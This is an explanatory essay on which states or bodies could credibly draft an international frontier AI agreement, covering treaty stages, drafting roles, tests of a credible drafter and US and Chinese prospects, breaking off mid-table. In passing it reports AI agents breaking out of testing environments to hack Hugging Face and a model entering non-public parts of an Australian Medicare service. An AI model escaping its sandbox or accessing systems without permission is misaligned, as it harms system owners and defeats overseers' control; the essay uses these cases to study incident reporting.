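# Who Could Credibly Draft an International AI Agreement

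## What drafting an AI agreement involves and where talks stand

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a text in which governments, sometimes joined by companies, accept common rules for building and using AI systems. Several already exist. Governments have issued declarations at AI summits since 2023, the United Nations General Assembly has passed resolutions, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. None of these sets binding limits on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A small number of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train these models.

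At the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). If these governments want a treaty, somebody has to call the talks, write a first text and carry it through to adoption. Who drafts the treaty affects what it says and who is willing to sign it.

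### From mandate to entry into force

A treaty is a written agreement that is binding under international law on the states that consent to it. The UN's cybercrime convention, a recent global treaty on digital technology, went through the usual stages in order.

It began with a negotiating mandate, the formal decision that authorises talks and sets their scope, forum and deadline. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, for a Russian proposal to set up a committee to write the convention. The United States and the European Union's members voted against it but took part anyway, since staying away would have left the wording to others.

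Mandates also vary in how much support they have and how much they require of states. In late 2024 Nigeria, speaking for the African states, introduced a resolution on tax cooperation that opened negotiations on a tax convention. It won 125 votes in committee, according to the United Nations' *Concluding Its Session, Second Committee Approves 4 Resolutions, 2 Decisions*. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have gone less far, and they run by consensus, so any participating state can block a decision. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that in November 2026 the states there agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and made no commitment to binding rules. Under such a mandate, states might not have to negotiate on a draft treaty, however good it was.

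The next step is the zero draft, the first full text put before negotiators. Its author picks the structure, the definitions and the defaults. Delegations then put square brackets around the words they dispute, and anyone who wants a change has to win support for it. In the final session of the cybercrime talks, for example, Iran called votes to delete several human rights safeguards and lost. Russia had won the mandate for those talks and submitted a complete draft in 2021, but the committee worked from a text that its Algerian chair assembled from many states' proposals.

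Negotiation is slow and repetitive. Delegates read the text article by article, send the hardest clauses to small groups, and receive a revised version from the chair. Near the end, the chair usually offers a package in which every side gives something up. The cybercrime committee worked this way from early 2022 to August 2024. Its rules allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed, so a lone objector had reason to settle.

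Adoption fixes a treaty's wording. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), it requires the consent of all the states involved or, at an international conference, two thirds of those voting, unless the states choose another rule. The General Assembly adopted the cybercrime convention in December 2024, five years after the mandate to negotiate it. Adoption does not bind any state, and a state that then signs, subject to ratification, accepts only a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. A state consents to be bound by ratifying, which domestic law often makes difficult. In the United States, for example, a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

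The last step is entry into force. The cybercrime convention requires ratification by any forty states. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by all 44 states it lists, and thirty years later it is still not in force. Whoever drafts an AI treaty has to choose between these models. Naming the United States and China in the entry-into-force clause would let either one hold up the treaty indefinitely, but if the clause names neither, the treaty may come into force without the two countries that matter most to it.

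### The separate jobs of a drafter

"Drafter" can refer to several jobs, and in the cybercrime talks different parties held most of them. Russia was the sponsor, the state that puts a proposal forward and collects votes for it. The General Assembly was the convenor, the body that brings the parties together. An Algerian diplomat chaired the committee, running the sessions and judging when negotiators were ready to compromise, and was also the penholder, who writes and revises the text under negotiation. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime was the secretariat, which circulated documents, kept the record and helped with wording. The UN's offices in New York and Vienna hosted the sessions, and Viet Nam hosted the signing ceremony in October 2025. Technical advisers, including prosecutors and computer security specialists, told negotiators what a clause would require in practice.

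One actor can hold several of these jobs. France did so in September 2026, when it used its presidency of the UN Security Council to call a meeting on frontier AI and had its foreign minister chair it. This is efficient for a single meeting. Over years of treaty talks the jobs conflict, because a sponsor has to campaign for an outcome while a chair has to be trusted by the states that oppose it. When the sponsor also writes the text, opponents check every clause for an advantage to the sponsor. But chairs can often draft the text without much complaint, since they can present each revision as a record of what delegations said.

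The less visible jobs also carry influence. A host pays for the venue and issues the visas, which gives it some say over who attends. Small delegations with few lawyers tend to rely on the secretariat for wording. Because AI is so technical, an adviser who defines a dangerous capability may shape the agreement more than the diplomat who negotiates the article using that definition. A state or body that would make a poor sponsor could therefore still make a good chair or adviser.

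### What kind of text

The job also depends on the type of agreement. A political declaration is the easiest to draft. It is not legally binding and needs no ratification, and companies can sign it alongside states. One example is the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on Government.nl, which President Emmanuel Macron of France secured on 9 November 2026. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, clearer responsibility for those who build them, and shared warnings of serious incidents. Developers agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to build mechanisms for shutting their models down. The declaration does not define a frontier model or set any numerical limits.

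Such vagueness makes a declaration quick to write and join. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six signatory states a day after the meeting; the Dutch government listed nine; two weeks later Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed when Stanciuc wrote, although the US Treasury secretary joined the discussion. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak. The drafter of such a text needs access to leaders and a sense of what each will accept, but only modest technical help.

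The balance reverses for a technical standard, which specifies how to do or measure something, such as how to test whether a model can help an amateur make a pathogen. Its drafters need engineers, laboratories and access to the models. They can leave political consent until later, because a standard is voluntary until a law, a contract or a regulator requires it, which can happen quickly. Macron argued in November that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the Paris principles, according to a UN news service report carried by allAfrica (2026). If governments followed that advice, whoever wrote the tests behind those principles would in effect have written trade rules.

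A narrow treaty sets binding rules on one problem. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a study of treaty design for AI by Villalobos and Maas, lists many proposals of this type, including bans on autonomous weapons, moratoria on particular kinds of system and a convention with strict safety rules for certain AI development. The drafter of such a treaty needs definitions exact enough for a lawyer to apply and an inspector to check. The drafter also needs the agreement of the states that own the technology, since a treaty creates no duties for a state that stays out.

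The fourth option is a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and institutions and leaves detailed obligations to later protocols. States protected the ozone layer this way, with a convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol two years later. They tried the same with climate change, but the 1992 convention led to the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and then a long dispute. The drafter of a framework convention needs broad acceptance and skill in designing institutions, and can leave much of the science for later. Villalobos and Maas favour this form for AI but warn that many framework conventions have achieved little. They say one on AI should combine its wide scope with specific obligations on issues where states already converge. This hybrid would probably work better than a bare framework, but the drafter could leave less of the science for later, because the specific obligations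 need the same precision as a narrow treaty.

Recent practice favours the weaker forms. Maas and Villalobos noted in their survey *International AI Institutions* (2023) that the United States had been moving from treaties towards non-binding agreements. At the Security Council in September 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, went further, warning that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A drafter who wants binding rules will face this resistance from the start.

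### Why AI is hard to write rules for

Few organisations can build frontier models, and most of those that can are American or Chinese. In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres similarly said that the capacity to weaponise AI lay with two countries and a limited number of companies. A treaty ratified by 150 states could therefore still leave most of the relevant laboratories uncovered. If only the United States and China accepted it, it would cover most of them but give other countries little reason to respect it. The concentration does help drafters in one way, because inspectors would have few sites to watch.

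Treaty negotiations are also slow. The cybercrime convention took five years from mandate to adoption. If governments had begun negotiating an AI treaty when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, they would still be negotiating on that timetable. The usual remedy is to write a number into the text, as the European Union did when it attached extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A number is easy to check, but it becomes outdated as developers learn to get the same ability from less computation. A drafter can instead refer to what a model can do, which stays current longer but requires agreed tests. The treaty can also let an expert body set and revise the threshold, which requires states to trust that body.

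The third obstacle is that companies hold most of the knowledge. *International AI Institutions* relays a warning from Bak-Coleman and colleagues that researchers who study digital technology often cannot get the data, whereas climate scientists have rich public records. The Center on International Cooperation, citing the UN's scientific panel on AI, reports that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. A treaty that covered only products on the market would not have applied, because the agents were still being tested. To write a clause that covers such cases, drafters need to know how developers test and use their systems internally. The Paris signatories partly addressed these cases by promising shutdown mechanisms that extend to training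 and internal use. On outside evaluation, they promised only what is "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so the companies still largely decide what outsiders see.

### The position in early December 2026

No body has a mandate to negotiate a treaty on frontier AI. On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risks and urged them to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Only the member states, not the Secretary-General, can authorise talks.

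The closest thing to a formal step came two days later, when the UN announced that the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic matters, had approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports a vote of 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gives 42 abstentions and says the full Assembly will consider the draft in December. The draft affirms the UN's role in discussions of civilian AI and addresses support for the UN's existing scientific panel and dialogue. Neither outlet reports any provision for treaty talks, yet the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom and Japan opposed the draft. The cybercrime mandate passed on a similar split, which suggests that a majority could probably open AI negotiations over Western objections. However, that majority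 could not force the US government, which has jurisdiction over the American developers, to take part.

The main events so far are these.

- 1–2 November 2023: The United Kingdom hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the United States and China both endorse a declaration.
- 21 March 2024: The General Assembly adopts its first resolution on AI, as Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024) reported.
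- 21–22 May 2024: At a second summit, in Seoul, leading developers accept voluntary safety commitments.
- 5 September 2024: The Council of Europe opens its AI convention for signature.
- 10–11 February 2025: France hosts a third summit, and the United States and the United Kingdom decline to sign its statement.
- 26 August 2025: The General Assembly creates a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.
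- February 2026: India hosts the fourth summit, in New Delhi.
- July 2026: The Global Dialogue meets for the first time.
- 23 September 2026: The Security Council holds its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.
- September 2026: The United States and China reach a narrow arrangement on AI incidents.
- 9 November 2026: States and companies sign the Paris declaration, which cites a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" that the leaders of Finland and Norway issued, as Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* notes.
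- 21 November 2026: The autonomous weapons talks in Geneva end with an extension to 2028.
- 23 November 2026: Guterres calls for discussions on a risk framework.
- 25 November 2026: The UN announces the Second Committee's vote on the Russian draft.
- Early December 2026: The draft awaits the full General Assembly, and no negotiation on a frontier AI treaty has a mandate.

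## Four tests of a credible drafter

A drafter is credible if the other parties would be willing to negotiate from its text and the wording would work if they adopted it. Four tests help identify a credible drafter.

- Technical capacity is the ability to write AI obligations that are precise, measurable and checkable.
- Legitimacy is the acceptance, by those an agreement would bind or affect, that the drafter has a right to propose its terms.
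- Neutrality is the absence of a stake or alignment that would lead one side to distrust the drafter's text.
- Access is a working channel to the governments and developers whose consent or information the text needs, above all in the United States and China.

The tests are easier to apply to a particular piece of drafting. Take this clause:

> Each party shall report any serious AI incident within its jurisdiction to the other parties within 72 hours.

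The wording is invented, but governments are already discussing the idea. In September 2026 the US and Chinese presidents agreed to set up a channel to warn each other of AI incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. A month later Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a pilot in which countries would agree on categories of incident and exchange reports securely, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

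### Whether the author matters

The tests are worth applying only if it makes a difference who writes the text. The argument that it does goes like this:

1. Negotiators work from one text, and most of the wording that nobody disputes survives to the end.
2. Disputing wording takes effort. A delegation has to notice the problem, write an alternative and win support for it.
3. Delegations have little time and few lawyers, so they fight over the clauses they care about most and let the rest pass.
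4. The author therefore settles much of the treaty by default.

Suppose the first draft of the reporting clause defines a serious incident as one that has caused death or major damage. A state that also wants reports of near misses has to persuade the others to widen the definition. If the draft had included near misses, the developers' home governments would have had to argue for removing them.

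The first premise applies only to the text that negotiators accept as their basis, and writing first does not guarantee that acceptance, as Russia found in the cybercrime talks. The second premise depends on the voting rule. Under a consensus rule, any state can easily block a clause it dislikes, but adding one takes everyone's agreement, so the author gains more from what the draft leaves out than from what it includes. Where states can vote, a clause already in the draft is harder to remove. Iran's failed attempts to delete human rights safeguards from the cybercrime convention fit this pattern, although the majority that kept the safeguards might also have voted to insert them.

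Sceptics reply that powerful states decide the outcome no matter who drafts the agreement. A state has more bargaining power if it can do without an agreement, and the United States can do without an AI treaty more easily than a small country that relies on American models. The United States can therefore wait, make a private deal or refuse to sign until the others change the text. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, cite a precedent from trade. Richard Steinberg's study of the Uruguay Round, the talks of 1986–94 that created the World Trade Organization (WTO), concluded that poor countries' consent was nominal because their alternatives were so unattractive. But Steinberg also found that powerful states dominated the drafting of proposals that were then hard to amend, which they probably would not have done if authorship made no difference.

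*Political leadership and regime formation* (Oran Young, 1991) distinguishes three forms of leadership in the bargaining that creates international institutions. Structural leaders turn material power, such as money or a large market, into bargaining leverage. Entrepreneurial leaders use negotiating skill to frame the issues, broker deals and find terms every side can accept. Intellectual leaders supply ideas that change how negotiators understand the problem.

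The sceptics are right about structural leadership, since clever wording will not bring in a US government that wants no treaty, but their opponents are right about the other two forms. Wong's proposal relies on both of these. Wong compared AI with aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes, and so gave negotiators a reason to count events that harmed nobody. Wong also suggested that small groups of interested countries start with a pilot, which hesitant governments might accept. Young thought that much of the real work happens when different types of leadership interact. Power will probably settle whether there is a duty to report and which states it binds. The drafter will have more influence over definitions, deadlines and procedures, which can decide whether the duty has any effect, because a state could ratify a clause with a high enough threshold and never file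 a report.

### Technical capacity

A clause is precise if two lawyers would apply it to the same event and reach the same result. It is measurable if its threshold depends on something people can observe, and checkable if an outsider can find out whether a state complied.

The hard part of the reporting clause is defining an incident. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the company notified the EU authorities, but Californian officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. GovAI recommends that reporting rules cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.

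Near misses are harder to define than injuries. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. This was probably a serious incident if the threshold depends on what the model did, because it got into a government system without permission, but probably not if the threshold depends on harm. A threshold based on conduct looks better for this reason, but one that is too low would send governments more reports of failed attempts than they could handle. To set it well, a drafter has to know how often agents test their limits, what developers' logs record and whether investigators can trace an attack to a particular model.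 The last two are open problems, judging by GovAI's requests for more reliable attribution of agents and for rules on which data developers must keep.

One sign of technical capacity is a staff that has tested frontier models. A better sign is that the drafters have tried out their draft on past incidents and published a list of those it would have caught. Scientists did similar trials for the nuclear test ban. In 1976 governments at the disarmament talks in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to work out how seismometers could detect secret nuclear tests. The group spent two decades designing a monitoring network and running trials of it, and the negotiators of the 1996 treaty based their seismic monitoring on that work.

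The United States and China seem to pass this test easily, because most of the people who understand frontier models work there. But their expertise helps a treaty only if it gets into the text. EconoTimes reported that, as of mid-November 2026, neither government had said publicly what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff their channel or what should follow an alert. Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

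### Legitimacy

Russia won the vote for the cybercrime mandate, but the 60 states that voted against it would have been suspicious of a Russian text from the start. The chair's text passed the test of legitimacy, since states that had opposed the talks negotiated from it. A majority vote is therefore weak evidence of legitimacy. The evidence is stronger when opponents propose amendments instead of rejecting a draft outright, when the drafter publishes the comments it receives and explains what it did with them, and when countries without an AI industry get a say before the main choices are fixed.

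These signs indicate whether others believe the drafter has a right to propose terms. Buchanan and Keohane call this belief legitimacy in the sociological sense, and distinguish it from legitimacy in the normative sense, in which an institution actually has the right it claims. They wrote about bodies that make rules and penalize violations, such as the WTO. A drafter only proposes rules, so it needs less authority, but their criteria are still useful because they separate good results from fair procedure.

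On results, an institution's claim weakens if a feasible alternative would bring significantly greater benefits. On procedure, an institution should keep to its own declared rules and goals, and it should be accountable. Accountability requires that somebody has standards to judge the institution by, information about its conduct and the power to penalize it. Buchanan and Keohane add that the institution must be accountable to the right people. They note that the World Bank was highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. Outsiders therefore need enough information to challenge the terms of accountability as well as the institution's performance. At a minimum, the institution must not persist in serious injustices, such as violations of basic human rights.

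A drafting process may have good results or a fair procedure without having both. A few engineers from the leading developers might write the best reporting clause available while the countries that suffer the incidents have no say in it. A committee of every UN member might consult everyone and still produce only a vague request that states report incidents "as appropriate". For Buchanan and Keohane, an institution has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more of their criteria it meets. They would also tolerate a serious shortcoming if the alternatives are grim and the institution has the means and the will to correct it. By that reasoning, the engineers' clause could be an acceptable start, provided the other countries could later revise it.

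Buchanan and Keohane also deny that the consent of states is enough. Some governments abuse their own citizens and so have no legitimacy to pass on, and weak states are often in no position to refuse. Buchanan and Keohane give special weight to the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights, though they do not think this is enough either. China would surely reject a standard that ranked other states' consent above its own, and many governments in the UN would agree with it. The standard is therefore of limited use as a rule for negotiations, but it helps to separate legitimacy from effectiveness. China's consent would bring major laboratories under the reporting clause but, on this account, would do little to make the clause legitimate. The consent of most small democracies would help to make it legitimate but would bring in few, if any, major laboratories.

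### Neutrality

A report of a serious incident is sensitive because it may describe a weakness that an attacker could use, or reveal what an unreleased model can do. Companies may fear that a regulator will punish them for what they admit, so GovAI suggests trying out safe harbours, which protect those who report early and candidly. Neither Washington nor Beijing will want the other to read about flaws in its country's models. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts see room for agreed communication protocols between the two, but that mistrust stands in the way. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that the two governments might begin by exchanging technical information that isn't sensitive.

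The reporting clause therefore has to say who receives the reports, who else may read them and how much detail they contain. If the drafter names itself or a close ally as the recipient, the other side will suspect an intelligence operation. Sending every report to every party, as the sample clause requires, avoids that suspicion but would probably lead states to report as little as possible.

If rivals have already trusted a drafter with a similar job, that shows they consider it neutral. It also helps if the drafter has no frontier developer to protect and if its text places burdens on the drafter too. Algeria passed the test in January 1981, when the United States and Iran, which had no diplomatic relations, ended the hostage crisis through declarations that Algeria issued and both accepted. Algeria was representing Iran's interests in Washington at the time, so a drafter can have ties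 to one side and still be neutral, as long as those ties do not make either side distrust the text.

Finland and Norway hosted the online meeting of leaders at which Wong spoke, and they said that expert talks would follow, without giving a timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). They seem neutral because neither is home to a leading frontier developer, but both belong to NATO, whose strongest member is the United States. Their membership may not matter for a list of incident categories, though China would have more reason to object if either country proposed to store the reports.

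### Access

The reporting clause needs the agreement of the states where developers train their models, above all the United States and China. Other countries could share reports of incidents that affect them. They would learn that an agent had broken into a hospital or a bank, but often not why, because the explanation is in the developer's records.

A drafter also needs enough access to governments to learn which version of a clause they might accept. On 19 November 2026, President Donald Trump opposed global regulation of AI at a summit in Shenzhen, while Chinese President Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But two months earlier, the Trump administration had proposed a "notification mechanism" to China for AI incidents that could affect national security,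 as ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reported. The US government may object less to reporting incidents than to a global body that collects the reports. A drafter who knew only about Trump's speech might drop the reporting clause.

A drafter's access is useful if it reaches people who can make decisions. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced the proposal on 20 September after talks with China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, and the two presidents agreed to a channel later that week. Other signs of useful access are written comments from both capitals on a draft and developers' willingness to share unpublished information. Attendance at meetings is a poor guide to such access, as Bessent's presence at the Paris discussion in November showed.

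### Where the tests conflict

A country often gains access through its political alignment. A close partner of the United States may hear early about incidents at American companies, but that partnership also gives China a reason to distrust its draft. Some scholars of mediation think a mediator that favors one side can be more credible than a neutral one because it can influence that side. This argument is relevant to Singapore's role between Washington and Beijing.

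Acquiring technical capacity can also make a drafter less neutral. Wong pointed out that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers. Because these companies would have to report, they have an interest in advising the drafter to set the reporting threshold high. The drafter can check their advice against evidence from independent evaluators and from companies that AI agents have breached, but both groups see only part of what happens inside a laboratory.

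Legitimacy and access conflict over which countries take part. If every country helps write the clause, more countries will accept it, but the US government is more likely to treat it as the global regulation that Trump opposes. A channel between two governments avoids this problem by leaving everyone else out. If an American model broke into an Australian system, the US could alert China without having to tell Australia.

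### One drafter or several

Probably no single actor can pass all four tests, but none has to, because several can share the work. Technical capacity is the easiest to borrow. A technical body could write the incident categories as an annex while diplomats wrote the duty to report. Some of this work has begun. Mathias Cormann, head of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), called coordinated transparency and incident reporting the most critical infrastructure for frontier AI safety to build now, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. A drafter can also borrow access by working with a co-sponsor that Washington or Beijing listens to. A mandate from a body with wide membership can supply part of the legitimacy, though Russia's experience suggests that a divided vote supplies less.

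Neutrality is much harder to borrow. If a developer's staff write the definition of a serious incident and a neutral chair copies it into the draft, the definition still favours the developer. The penholder therefore has to be neutral and know enough to notice when an adviser's wording is slanted. It does not need to know how to design a test for dangerous behaviour, but it should be able to ask why a proposed threshold would have missed the Hugging Face breach, and to get a second opinion on the answer.

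Dividing the work slows drafting because each handover takes time. The text can also change meaning between the experts who define an incident and the lawyers who turn the definition into a duty, and governments that dislike the result can blame whichever member of the team they trust least. The arrangement works best if one actor is responsible for the text throughout and the others' roles are published, so that a government reading the reporting clause can find out who chose the threshold and on what evidence.

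## The United States and China as lead or joint drafters

The United States and China are both indispensable to an AI agreement, because most frontier developers work under their laws and the agreement would fail at its main purpose if either stayed out. Whether either could credibly lead the drafting depends on whether other governments would negotiate from its text. A treaty on oil production would achieve little without Saudi Arabia, for example, but few climate diplomats would ask Saudi Arabia to write it.

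An indispensable party can protect itself without writing the draft. It can object to the parts of another party's draft that it dislikes and decline to ratify the result. It is also a less credible drafter, because its own companies gain or lose from the definitions it writes. In Young's terms, the United States and China have plenty of structural leadership. They would also need to broker terms that others can accept, which is hard for a government that is unsure it wants an agreement or whose rival suspects its motives.

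### A draft from the United States

No other state could match the technical capacity of the United States. American officials can call on the developers of most frontier models, and Congress could compel those companies to hand over records. American diplomats have also written AI texts that other governments accepted. The United States drafted the General Assembly's first AI resolution, which China co-sponsored and which passed without a vote in March 2024. More than fifty states endorsed the State Department's 2023 declaration on military uses of AI, but China did not. Both texts were non-binding and came from the Biden administration.

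The Trump administration has shown no wish to write a global text. On 23 September 2026, Kratsios warned the Security Council against "global governance", according to the US mission's transcript, which the Center on International Cooperation cites. The warning covered dialogue "in this forum and in others", so moving the talks out of the UN would not meet the objection. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* describes him telling the same council a year earlier that the UN would not dictate American AI policy, so he was not simply reacting to the French meeting.

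President Trump's own statements have shifted more. In mid-September, Trump called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. In early November, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. The speech against global regulation followed two weeks later in Shenzhen. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that Trump has described beating China as the main thing that matters in AI.

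These remarks can be reconciled, because Trump seems willing to accept safeguards that the US government chooses and can drop, but not rules that others could enforce against American companies. The warning channel with China fits that pattern. If the administration drafted an agreement now, the text would probably be short, bilateral and non-binding, and would deal with incidents that threaten national security.

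Even a US government that wanted a treaty would have trouble as its sole author. The closest precedent is the Baruch Plan of June 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. It was the best technical text available, drawing on work by a panel that included Robert Oppenheimer, but it failed because it was not neutral. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed to give them up only after the system of control was working, so the Soviet Union would have had to accept inspection first. The Soviet Union replied within days that the bombs should be eliminated first, and the talks never recovered.

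A US draft on AI would run into a similar problem if it froze the current ranking of developers. If it limited the computing power used in training, for example, Chinese officials would ask whether the limit was set at a level American companies had already reached. They would also consider it alongside US export controls on advanced chips, which already aim to slow Chinese AI development. American allies have their own complaint, because the US restricted foreign access to models in June 2026.

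### What the new Congress can change

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Their committees can then improve an American draft by holding hearings and subpoenaing companies for the incident records that a drafter needs. Congress can also define a reportable incident in domestic law, and American negotiators could later offer that definition to other countries as a tested clause. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged strong AI legislation much more likely after the election, but noted that it would still need Trump's signature. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses.

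The president conducts treaty negotiations. Congress cannot start them, and no majority in either house can make the president propose a treaty or submit one to the Senate. Senate approval would need 67 votes with every senator present, so Democrats would have to win over Republicans. In 1999 the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty by 51 to 48, after President Clinton had signed it.

Congress can avoid the two-thirds rule by approving an international agreement with a simple majority in each house, as it did in 1972 for the interim accord that limited American and Soviet missiles. The president was a Republican and Congress was Democratic, as will be the case in 2027, but Richard Nixon had negotiated the accord and wanted it approved. The procedure helps only when the president supports an agreement but lacks the votes of 67 senators.

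Foreign governments should probably care more about how long a treaty takes to negotiate than about the next Congress. On the cybercrime convention's timetable, a treaty whose negotiation began in 2027 would be ready in about 2032, after the 2028 presidential election and perhaps during the term after that. A drafter would be unwise to write only for Trump or to assume that the next president will be keener on a treaty.

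### A draft from China

China says it wants global AI rules with the UN at their centre. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping called on countries to coordinate their governance rules and technical standards and to form a broadly agreed global framework soon, according to Qianlong's full text of the speech (2026). He also asked that measures against loss of control keep pace with the technology. In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi repeated the call for an AI governance structure based on general consensus "soon", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat says Global Governance Initiative increasingly relevant* (2026).

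Wang was speaking at a forum in Xiong'an, a new city south of Beijing. The forum produced a text, often called the "Xiong'an Vision", that could be mistaken for a Chinese proposal. People's Daily Online's *2026全球治理论坛（雄安）发布《论坛愿景文件》* (2026) carries the official Chinese version, whose title means "Forum Vision Document". Only one of its ten points concerns AI. In it, the participants call for the UN to be the core platform for AI governance, for all countries to take part equally, for an open-source ecosystem and for AI to stay under human control.

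The vision has much less authority than a government proposal. It comes from "representatives" of 97 countries and international organisations, drawn from politics, universities, business and strategic studies, who attended a forum hosted by the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs. They did not commit their governments to anything. The AI paragraph also contains no definitions, thresholds or duties that could be copied into a treaty. It is useful mainly as a guide to what a Chinese draft would emphasise, notably open-source development. Chinese companies publish many of the leading open models, so a rule that favoured openness would suit them better than it would suit OpenAI or Anthropic.

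China has also set up an institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. It proposed the organisation in July 2025, and a year later Xi announced at a conference that it had come into being in Shanghai. He described it as an answer to calls from the Global South and a way to advance AI development and governance. He also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, along with AI application centres for the African Union, the Arab League and four other groups. China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at the conference, most of them in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

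Those 28 partnerships show how China could gather support, though a partnership does not imply membership of the organisation or a vote for a Chinese treaty. A country that wants training, weather-warning systems and cheap models has reasons to back a Chinese text even if it cares little about frontier risk. The organisation would be a poor venue for drafting that text. The United States would be very unlikely to negotiate from a draft written at a body that China founded and hosts, and moving the main negotiation to Shanghai would be awkward for China because it insists on the UN as the core platform.

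Legitimacy is the strongest part of China's case. In his July speech, Xi could point to a 2024 General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building, which China sponsored and which passed by consensus with American support. China's demand that every country take part on equal terms also appeals to governments that have no frontier developers and expect to live under rules written by others. But the resolution asked for help with access to AI, which countries could support without giving anything up. Winning support for a treaty on frontier AI would be much harder.

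China has more technical capacity to offer than its vague diplomatic texts suggest. Its regulators have issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI since 2022, while the United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law. Chinese regulators therefore have experience turning concerns about AI into legal duties for companies. However, the 2023 generative AI rules cover services offered to the public and exempt research that stays inside an organisation, so a treaty modelled on them would not have covered the Hugging Face breach.

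It is also unclear how hard China would push for limits. Its foreign ministry dismissed warnings about AI risk in September 2026. By 28 September China was calling its dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). One explanation is that Chinese officials worry about the technology but suspect that foreign warnings are a pretext for restrictions. In the July speech Xi objected to stretching the idea of national security in AI and to countries that put their own security above everyone else's. If this explanation is right, China would probably support rules on human control and resist any clause that could justify export controls.

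A Chinese draft would start with more support in a General Assembly vote than an American one, but it would be less likely to cover American developers. China cannot see their records, and the US government opposed even the modest Russian draft resolution in November. American officials would look for advantages to Chinese companies in a Chinese text, just as Soviet officials looked for American advantages in the American proposal of 1946.

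### What the two governments agreed in Washington

Each government can block the other's text, so the remaining option is for them to write one together. They have made a small start. Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in May 2026 to launch AI talks, the first under the Trump administration, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Biden's officials had held a single session with China, in Geneva in 2024. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two sides met in New York alongside trade consultations, just before Xi's state visit in September. They discussed sharing information on risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

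Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. On AI, the two governments agreed only to hold a dialogue and to set up a channel for incidents, and they announced this in separate texts. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a story that ChinaTechNews reposted, quotes both texts, so they can be compared.

| Point | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
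| Status of the dialogue | The countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | Bilateral, for "SI incidents" | Bilateral, for "AI incidents" |

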